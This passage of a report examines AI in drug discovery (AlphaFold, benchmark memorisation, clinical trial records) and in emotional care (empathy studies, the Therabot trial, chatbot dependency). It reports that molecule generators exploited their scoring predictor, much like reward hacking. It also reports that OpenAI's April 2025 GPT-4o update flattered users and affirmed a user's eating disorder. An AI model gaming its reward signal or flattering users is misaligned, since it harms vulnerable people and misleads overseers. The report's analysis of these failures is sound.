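| Improve the molecule | Tests of potency, solubility and breakdown by liver cells | Days or weeks | Yes, on proxies |
| Animal studies | Toxic effects, and benefit in animals with a similar illness | Months | Partly |
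| Phase 1 | Safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | Several months | No |
| Phase 2 | Signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients | Several months to two years | No |
| Phase 3 | Benefit and safety in 300 to 3,000 patients | One to four years | No |
| Approval | A regulator's judgement of all the evidence | Months | No |

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which takes its figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), estimates that about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25–30% from phase 3. At these rates, about one drug in sixteen gets through all three phases. If AI raised only the phase 1 rate, to 90%, about one in twelve would get through. If it instead raised only the phase 2 rate, to 50%, about one in ten would.

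A company chooses a drug's target at the start of a project. It usually gets its first good evidence on whether that choice was right in Phase 2, which may be six years or more later.

### How AlphaFold won its contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Chemists want to know the shape because it determines which molecules can fit into the protein's pockets, but measuring it in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, scientists have run a contest in predicting protein shapes, called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Teams receive only the sequence of amino acids and submit their predictions, which independent assessors compare with the measured shapes.

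CASP's main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure and find the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and most atoms are between one and four ångströms across. The score is the average of the four percentages, so 60, 80, 95 and 100 would give a score of about 84.

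DeepMind's first AlphaFold won CASP in 2018 with a median score of just under 60 on the hardest proteins. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 on all of them. CASP's organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to results from laboratory methods.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 laboratory-measured structures from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the network to bring its predicted shapes closer to the measured ones. When given a new protein sequence, the program finds related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. If the 85th amino acid tends to differ in species where the 20th does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, so a change in one has to come with a matching change in the other. The network combines many such clues to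 estimate which parts lie close together, converts this estimate into a three-dimensional shape, and runs the result through itself a few more times to refine it.

DeepMind also had the network predict the unmeasured shapes of about 350,000 proteins, then trained it further on its most confident predictions. This was the closest AlphaFold came to self-play, but unlike in a game, there were no rules for checking whether the predictions were right.

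AlphaFold is therefore an example of recipe transfer in a broad sense. DeepMind again took a problem with an exact score and trained a large network on it, but this network learned from half a century of other researchers' measurements instead of by trial and error. CASP also provided a trusted test that had been running for 26 years. Few parts of medicine have had as much of the preparation Wei recommends.

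### What the structures are good for

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have published more than 200 million predicted structures, free for anyone to use. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that Hassabis founded within Google's parent company in 2021, says over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries use them. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

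The predictions can also help chemists find molecules. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes studies in which researchers searched for new binding molecules using either AlphaFold 2's structures or measured ones. The two approaches found similar numbers of molecules of similar quality. The predicted structures had looked worse in earlier tests on known molecules, so in this case those proxy tests gave too low an estimate of the model's usefulness.

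But a chemist who knows a protein's shape still has to find out which molecules will bind to it, how tightly, and what they will do in the body. Isomorphic Labs acknowledges that structures alone were not enough for real drug programmes. In 2024 it and Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which predicts how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA or a small molecule. In February 2026 it announced a private successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), which also estimates how tightly a molecule binds and looks for binding pockets that nobody has noticed.

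### Molecules unlike the training data

Drug designers most need help with new molecules and little-studied pockets, which are rare in the training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems handle them. The benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 measured complexes (proteins with a molecule attached) that laboratories released after the systems' training data ended. To succeed, a system had to place the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position and get the molecule's distances from the surrounding protein nearly right.

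Škrinjar and colleagues gave each complex a score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest training example. All four systems did worse as similarity fell. IPT's *Co-Folding Models* puts the success rate at about 20% for the most unfamiliar complexes. The systems usually modelled the protein well and found the right pocket, but positioned the molecule incorrectly within it.

The unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional physics-based program the protein's true shape, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. They also tested a crude form of copying, which built the protein from the closest training example and put the new molecule where the old one had been. On familiar complexes, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3's performance, especially when they judged only the molecule's position.

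Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than its predecessor, so more of the test cases resembled its training data, but it did no better on the cases that remained unfamiliar. AlphaFold 2 did well on proteins unlike any in the archive because it could learn from billions of related sequences produced by evolution, but no such evolutionary record exists for a newly invented drug.

This weakness is easy to miss because 75% of the molecules in the new benchmark, and 87% of the complexes in a popular older one, were fairly similar to something in the training data. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* also finds that the AI systems generally beat older methods but have trouble with new binding positions. In *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, Walters describes the same decline in two later systems, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3. He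 also tested Boltz-2 on molecules that bind away from a protein's main pocket. It put most of them in the main pocket, typically 10 to 20 ångströms from the right place, perhaps because the archive has hundreds of examples of binding there and only a few elsewhere.

Isomorphic Labs says IsoDDE has gone a long way towards solving this problem. Clinical Laboratory International reports that it succeeded on 50% of the least familiar complexes in the Runs N' Poses benchmark, against 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. This would be a big improvement, though half the predictions would still be wrong. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody outside the company has replicated its results. Scientific American reported that scientists who build open systems can only guess how IsoDDE achieved them.

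Predictions of binding strength have a similar history. Researchers usually train models for this task on a collection called PDBbind and test them on a set called CASF. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues found in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (2025) that 49% of the test complexes had a very close match in the training collection, often with nearly the same binding strength. They wrote a simple program that predicted each test complex's strength by averaging those of the five most similar training complexes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the true strengths, competitive with some published neural networks.

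Graber and colleagues then removed the close matches and retrained two leading models. Pafnucy's score dropped nearly to that of the simple lookup program, while GenScore's fell much less. Their own model, GEMS, kept its high score. Some of the earlier success was therefore memorisation, which fits Chollet's complaint that training data can raise a system's skill without improving its ability to generalise. But the GEMS result suggests that models can learn something more general when developers remove the close matches.

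### Generators that please the scorer

AI systems can also propose new molecules, which a scoring program then ranks. In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, Renz and colleagues (2019) showed that some of these scores measure usefulness poorly. Their generator inserted one carbon atom at random into a known molecule and kept the result if it was chemically valid and new. This trivial program beat several sophisticated neural networks on a standard set of tests, which rewarded valid, varied and novel molecules that resembled known ones overall.

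They also examined generators that search for molecules with a strong predicted effect on a target. One predictor guided the search, and a second, trained on other data about the same target, checked the results. The resulting molecules scored very well with the first predictor and much worse with the second. The generators had partly learned to exploit the guiding predictor's errors, much as language models learn to exploit a reward model.

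In this case the problem is fairly easy to fix. Chemists can make a few of the molecules and measure whether they bind, and developers can use the results to correct the predictor. It is much harder to correct a laboratory test that gives misleading results about how a drug will work in patients.

### What happened in patients

Jayatunga and colleagues made the first systematic count of trial results for AI-discovered drugs in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of 24 molecules from AI-focused biotechnology companies that had completed phase 1, 21 (about 88%) had succeeded, well above the 40–65% that they took as the historical average. In phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which was about average. With so few drugs, the true phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

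The difference between the phases makes sense. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate a molecule and absorb it properly, and chemists have quick laboratory tests for many of the relevant properties. Phase 2 tests a theory about the disease. But the phase 1 figure may overstate AI's success, because it includes some older drugs being tried on a new disease, and companies already knew a good deal about their safety.

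A 2026 update, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, is more encouraging, though again based on limited data. It reports that 45% of drugs at AI-focused companies advanced from phase 2, against 29% across the industry. Whether a drug advances depends on a company's funding and appetite for risk as well as on trial results. Although Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, has an obvious interest in a favourable answer, he said in September 2026 that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher clinical success rate. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) quotes his explanation that too few had finished late-stage trials.

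Several of the best-known early programmes have ended. In 2020, the British company Exscientia and its partner Sumitomo began testing DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive–compulsive disorder that they described as the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials. Sumitomo dropped it after phase 1 because the results did not meet its criteria. Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug in 2023 after concluding that it would be hard to find a dose that worked without unacceptable side effects.

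That same year, BenevolentAI's eczema cream was safe in a phase 2a trial but relieved itching and inflammation no better than a placebo. Recursion, which bought Exscientia in 2024, tried an existing compound against a disease that causes abnormal blood vessels in the brain. In a phase 2 trial of 62 patients, the drug was safe, and the lesions seemed to shrink on scans at the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion ended the programme in 2025.

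Conventional drugs often fail in these ways too, so three or four failures are weak evidence about whether AI helps. But in both the eczema and the brain trials, patients tolerated the drug and did not clearly get better. We would expect this if the companies had handled the chemistry well but misunderstood the disease, though too low a dose could also explain it.

### Rentosertib and the measure of a lung

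The most impressive case for AI is Insilico's rentosertib, because AI helped to choose both the target and the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scarring gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK as a target, and its generative models designed molecules to block it. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that the company went from target to a candidate ready for animal safety studies in 18 months, while traditional methods would take three or four years.

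Insilico's phase 2a trial divided 71 patients in China among three doses and a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly assessed safety but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in those on the placebo.

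A gain would be remarkable in a disease that normally only gets worse, but each group had just 17 or 18 patients. The published 95% confidence intervals were 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. By a rough calculation from these intervals, the difference was about 119 ml, give or take 130 ml, so the trial could not rule out that the drug had no effect on breathing.

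Results from other drugs for the same disease give reason for caution. Pamrevlumab slowed the loss of lung capacity in a phase 2 trial of 103 patients, then failed in a phase 3 trial of 356. Insilico's supporters point out that rentosertib's benefit seemed to grow with the dose. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) describes a phase 3 trial of another drug, admilparant, in about 1,255 patients. The lower dose met the trial's main goal, but the higher dose missed statistical significance by an unknown margin, since the company has not published the figures. If benefit can fail to rise with dose in a trial that size, an apparent rise across groups of 18 is not very strong evidence.

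In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib to the first patient in a phase 3 trial (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company aims to recruit 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and treat them for 52 weeks. City News Service expects the trial to run until the end of 2029. The trial will mainly measure how fast patients lose forced vital capacity.

Even this final test measures a surrogate endpoint, forced vital capacity, in place of what patients with lung fibrosis want, which is to breathe comfortably and live longer. Surrogates let trials finish sooner and with fewer patients. Forced vital capacity is a fairly good one, since people whose capacity falls faster tend to die sooner, but a drug's effect on even a good surrogate may not match its effect on the outcome.

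After a heart attack, people with extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. Echt et al. (1991) reported a trial of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1,498 patients whose irregular beats the drugs had been shown to suppress. Of the 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate. An AI system trained on how well drugs suppress these beats would have learned to design drugs like these.

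### Two more medicines, and how much AI did

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to reaching patients. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* describes two phase 3 trials with a total of 1,801 patients. More than half the patients improved by at least 90% on the standard scale, and about 30% had completely clear skin. Scalp psoriasis cleared or nearly cleared in 77% of patients in one trial and 74% in the other, compared with 7% and 13% on a placebo and 42% and 30% on Otezla, an established drug.

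In a separate trial, over 35% of patients taking Takeda's AI-designed psoriasis pill had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, more than 2.5 times the rate for a rival pill, Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. These results need much less interpretation than rentosertib's, partly because clear skin is what the patients wanted.

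AI played a smaller part in zasocitinib than headlines suggest. The drug acts on TYK2, a protein that geneticists had already linked to psoriasis. Sotyktu, which acts on the same protein, won approval in 2022. Nimbus Therapeutics designed zasocitinib using physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and AIAIAI.FYI notes that people dispute whether to call it an AI drug. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design an excellent molecule for an established target.

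AIAIAI.FYI found no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval as of October 2026. But in September, China's regulator conditionally approved mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19 in adults. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* calls it the country's first AI-assisted innovative drug. The team took three and a half years from finding the candidate to completing its trials.

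The scientists started with a library of 49 billion compounds, each carrying an identifying DNA tag. A laboratory screen narrowed these to just over 100 promising compounds, a reduction by a factor of several hundred million. An AI model then cut these to nine in a few days, a reduction by a factor of about eleven, and six of the nine performed well in tests. Chemists can test a hundred compounds by hand, though it is laborious. AI also helped to refine the chosen molecule over the next two years, but nobody has published a comparison showing how the project would have gone without it.

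Isomorphic Labs, the company with the strongest claim to be carrying on AlphaFold's work, has yet to report any results in people. Hassabis had expected trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he pushed this back to the end of 2026 (CNA, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*). Isomorphic Labs (2026) still described its results as preclinical when it raised another $5 billion in November.

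### Better tests or more molecules

Drug companies have had large improvements in technology before. In 2012, the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues pointed out that chemists could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as in the early 1980s, and that working out a protein's structure took at least a thousand times less labour than 50 years earlier. Yet the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards to contrast it with Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

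Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). Companies choose candidates by testing them in models, such as cells in a dish or mice with an artificial version of the disease. A model's predictive validity is the correlation between its results and results in patients. Scannell and Bosley calculated that when successful drugs are rare, raising predictive validity by 0.1 can help as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. This effect is bigger than in the earlier example of a company choosing among 100 or 10,000 candidates.

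They also suggested why the models may have got worse on average. A very good model soon leads to very good drugs. Companies found many antibiotics this way, because a drug that kills bacteria in a dish or in an infected mouse will often cure a person. Once doctors can treat a disease well, companies have less reason to keep using its model. The diseases that remain, such as Alzheimer's, tend to be those whose models predict poorly, and companies have kept screening ever more compounds with those models.

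If Scannell and Bosley are right, a system that proposes a million well-made molecules for a poorly chosen target is of little use. Their argument rests on a simplified calculation, and nobody can measure predictive validity well for most models because so few candidates ever reach patients. AI may also help more than a hundredfold increase in screening would, because a better-designed molecule is a fairer test of the theory behind it. When a poor molecule fails, the company can't tell whether the target was wrong or the drug never reached it. But the trial record, with good phase 1 results and ordinary phase 2 results, fits Scannell and Bosley's account better than the view that chemistry was the main obstacle.

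### Using AI to improve the tests

The most promising reply is that AI can raise predictive validity too. Michael Levitt, a biophysicist who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, told Ren that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins, but "we don't have good computer models for patients". Developers could try to build patient models from what they know about people.

Some people are born with a version of a gene that does roughly what a drug would do. If they rarely get a disease, a drug that acts on the same protein is more likely to work against it. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel and colleagues (2024) estimated that drugs with this kind of support are 2.6 times as likely to get from trials to approval as those without it. An AI system that combined genetic records with tissue samples and medical histories might find such evidence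 for many more targets. It would learn from outcomes in people, millions of which hospitals have already recorded.

One success of this sort already exists. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19 and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. In the British RECOVERY trial, about half of 8,156 hospital patients later received it. After 28 days, 12% of them had died, compared with 14% of those who received only the usual care. Chemists had designed baricitinib years earlier without BenevolentAI's help, so the software's contribution was to help find a new use for it. Choosing that use was a decision about disease biology, where the optimistic argument has least evidence, and the trial supported it. But this was a single suggestion, and a drug that calms the immune system was a reasonable one to try on patients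 whose immune systems were damaging their lungs.

AI can also make the measurements in trials more reliable. In trials for a common liver disease, specialists grade the damage in tissue samples, and they often disagree. Singh reports that in December 2025 the FDA qualified an AI tool to help them, the first AI tool it had qualified for drug trials. If the grades are more consistent, a trial can detect a smaller benefit with the same number of patients. But a consistent grade is still a surrogate for whether a patient's liver will eventually fail.

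Automated laboratories could supply some of the missing data. Walters describes OpenBind, a project led by Oxford University and the Diamond Light Source, which aims to measure 500,000 structures in five years. That is about three times the number that AlphaFold 2 trained on, and it could include the unfamiliar molecules that current systems get wrong. The data would make binding a better test of AI systems, but binding would still be no more reliable for predicting how patients respond to a drug. Recursion has for years used robots to photograph cells under thousands of treatments and trained models on the pictures. The disappointing brain trial shows that a change in a cell's appearance can also be a poor predictor of how patients respond.

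Some AI systems now suggest the experiments as well. Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) describe Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse that reads the scientific literature, proposes a theory and a test, and interprets the data. They applied it to dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed that treatments might work by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested drugs to try. People carried out the laboratory work, and Robin used the results to suggest more drugs. One of these, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, made the cells clear more debris.

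Robin's cycle of guessing, testing and guessing again is much closer to research than a binding contest is, but each round of tests was done on cells in a dish. The idea that clearing more debris would preserve sight is still a theory. Because ripasudil is already in use, researchers could test it in patients without first doing years of chemistry and safety work, which would give them one more human result to learn from.

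## Emotional care: rated empathy and lasting benefit

How a user feels right after talking to a chatbot may be a poor predictor of how she will be doing in a few months. Emotional care looks easier to train AI on than drug design because a chatbot company can ask her how she feels as soon as the conversation ends.

Some parts of emotional care are fairly easy to score. Researchers can test whether a system recognises what someone is feeling and chooses a sensible response, and they can ask readers whether a reply seems caring. Over a longer period, they can use questionnaires to see whether someone's depression lifts. It is much harder to score whether a friend has come to know someone over the years, or has made their life better. A score may never capture being cared about, because that depends partly on what is going on in the carer.

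### Exams in emotional understanding

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro tested the first of these parts in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025). They gave six language models five standard tests written for people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves the company, and the test-taker chooses whether an employee will most likely feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The test-taker chooses among five responses, such as listening until he calms down and perhaps arriving late.

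| Test | What the test-taker has to do | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Say what someone is feeling | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Identify two mixed or successive emotions | 85% | 67% |
| STEM | Choose the best action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| GECo Management | Respond to someone else's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

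The models averaged 81% on the tests and the people 56%. The human figures come from the studies that first validated the tests, mostly on university students, so they may not represent people with more life experience. Memorised answers probably don't explain the models' lead, because it was largest on the two GECo tests, and at least one of these has copyrighted questions that the researchers could not reprint. GPT-4 could also write new questions of the same kind. People found the new tests about as hard as the originals overall, although some were much easier and others much harder.

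The tests have right answers, which experts chose or psychologists derived from theories of emotion. A model trained on a great deal of psychology may be very good at picking the answers a psychologist would. This is useful, but the tests supply the facts and a short list of responses, while someone sitting beside a crying colleague has to notice what is wrong and think of something to do. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real emotional conversations are often ambiguous and incomplete.

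### Kind words from a machine

AI also does well when people judge what it writes. Across four experiments in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht showed 556 people short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a person. In the third experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

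Raters who didn't know who had written the replies scored GPT-4's about 0.83 points higher for compassion than human ones on a five-point scale, and preferred them 74% of the time. When the researchers labelled each reply as AI or human, GPT-4's lead fell by more than half, to 0.38 points, but raters still preferred its replies 62% of the time.

The crisis volunteers were at a disadvantage because they are trained for telephone calls, in which they can hear the caller's voice and ask questions. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also collected replies from members of the public and kept the ones by the most compassionate writers. Raters thought these were as good as the volunteers' replies, which suggests that crisis training adds little to skill at writing a single kind paragraph. The raters were also judging replies to other people's troubles.

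An earlier study by Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on a public forum with doctors' answers. Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers in 78.6% of 585 judgements and rated them more empathetic. ChatGPT's answers were also much longer, and doctors answering strangers online probably have little time to write.

### The same words under another name

Other researchers have asked the people who receive the replies to rate them. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht describe an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which participants wrote about a difficult situation of their own and received a reply. They felt more heard by AI's replies than by people's, but gave lower ratings to any reply labelled as AI. Rubin and colleagues had AI write every reply and randomly labelled each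 one as human or AI. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathetic, but less so if they suspected that the writer had used AI to edit them.

Since the labels were random, the difference must have come from what people believed about the author. A system can't remove this penalty through better wording alone unless it hides that it is an AI.

Wenger and colleagues ran four studies to find out whether people would choose replies from a human or an AI. In the first, 152 people imagined themselves in painful situations, such as arriving to tell their father how much they loved him and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each situation they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", and received a reply that really came from that source. They chose the human deck 57% of the time. In the other three studies the figure was between 58% and 62%.

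Yet participants in all four studies rated the AI replies more highly. The difference was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies, but only about 0.2 when the researchers used human replies that earlier raters had judged good. In the last study, 148 people described events from their own lives, and those who had chosen each source at least once rated the AI replies about 0.26 higher. Each reply came from the source they had picked for that event, so they were rating AI and human replies to different events.

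People therefore rated AI's empathy higher but more often chose humans, so a developer's view of whether AI was ahead would depend on which measure they used. The preference for humans was mild, and about a quarter of participants in the first and last studies usually chose AI. But the humans offering empathy were all strangers, and Wenger and colleagues say they don't know how AI would compare with someone the participant already knows.

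### Whether people are better weeks later

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on conversations modelled on established forms of psychotherapy. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned each person to Therabot or a waiting list (*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*).

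According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and their concerns about eating fell by 19%. These figures overstate the chatbot's effect, because people tend to seek help when they are at their worst and many then improve anyway. After eight weeks, depression scores fell by about 7.9 points among Therabot users and 4.2 points among people on the waiting list. More than half of the improvement would therefore probably have happened without Therabot, but the remaining 3.7 points are still a substantial benefit for a piece of software.

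A waiting list is a weak comparison, just as ordinary lessons were for chess lessons. Therabot users also got attention, daily prompts and hope, any of which could have improved their mood. A trial against a human therapist, or against a chatbot that talked about something else, would show how much the therapy itself added. But the waiting list is a realistic alternative for many patients. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the trial's leaders, says there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the United States (Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025)). He also says nothing replaces in-person care.

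The result applies only to a system built for therapy. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the researchers' warning that companion chatbots can be highly engaging but have not been trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms. The researchers also caution that a chatbot without a clinician's oversight can be dangerous to someone in a crisis.

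OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ordinary chatbot use in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT, exchanging more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly varied whether participants typed or spoke, and whether they talked about personal matters. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

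People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or loneliness may have led to heavy use. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

### Wanting it and benefiting from it

A larger British experiment dealt with some of these problems. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 3,534 adults and controlled how friendly their chatbot was. They found a pattern in a language model's internal numbers that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and taking a friendly interest in the user. They made five versions of the model, from very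 warm to very formal, by adding or subtracting this pattern at different strengths.

In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics. The other 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

The table compares the warm versions with the formal ones in the main trial. Most figures are points on scales from 0 to 100.

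| Outcome | Warm versions compared with formal ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| How helpful | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood | 10 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference |
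| Social health after four weeks | No clear difference |

People found the warm versions less engaging over the weeks and the formal ones more engaging. But they were sadder to stop talking to the warm versions and more interested in having an AI companion afterwards. Their health was no better. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so the trial was large enough to detect even a small benefit.

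Talking about feelings didn't help either. People who did so finished the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by about 0.06 standard deviations, or roughly the difference between the 50th and 48th percentiles. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who talked about feelings were no better or worse off, while those who discussed politics were a little better off. This comparison is less certain because the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random. They suspect that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took time that people could have spent on something more useful.

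Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because about 68% of participants came to want it more and 41% came to like it less, so about 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The comparison between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it suggests one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a formal one, and one for every 11 if they also talked about feelings instead of politics.

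Some participants in the experiment used a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. They rated its memory 84 out of 100, against 33 for the model without this feature, but it made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health. A month of stored chats is much less than a friendship, but memory alone doesn't seem to provide what a friend does.

These participants were members of the public, and many may have had little to recover from, whereas everyone in the Therabot trial had serious symptoms. The model also had no training in therapy. The two trials are therefore compatible. Together they suggest that a chatbot can relieve symptoms when specialists design it to do so, but that making a general chatbot warmer mainly makes people want it.

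After one conversation, people liked the warm versions more, so a developer choosing on that basis would have picked one of them. But people rated all the versions as almost equally helpful. This is encouraging for anyone trying to design a better rating, because a slight change to the question can make the answers much less sensitive to warmth.

### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally showed what can happen when a company trains a model on approval. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported that a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT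 for affirmations celebrating hunger and received several, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT updates. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

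For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings count for a tenth of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for half, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. With these same scores, the flattering reply comes out ahead once the thumbs ratings count for more than a third of the total.

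OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before the release. Its automatic tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. It gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

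By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that one default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

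OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when its metrics looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and let some users try new versions early and give feedback. It admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

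The episode is an example of Goodhart's law in emotional care, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model's memory and training data, and described its explanation as an early assessment. The system of correction arguably worked, since people noticed the problem and OpenAI fixed it within days. But they noticed because the flattery was extreme, and the people who tried the update before its release had liked it, so a milder version might have passed every check.

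### Advice that takes your side

Later experiments suggest that people have trouble recognising flattery as a fault when they are the ones being flattered. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more balanced one.

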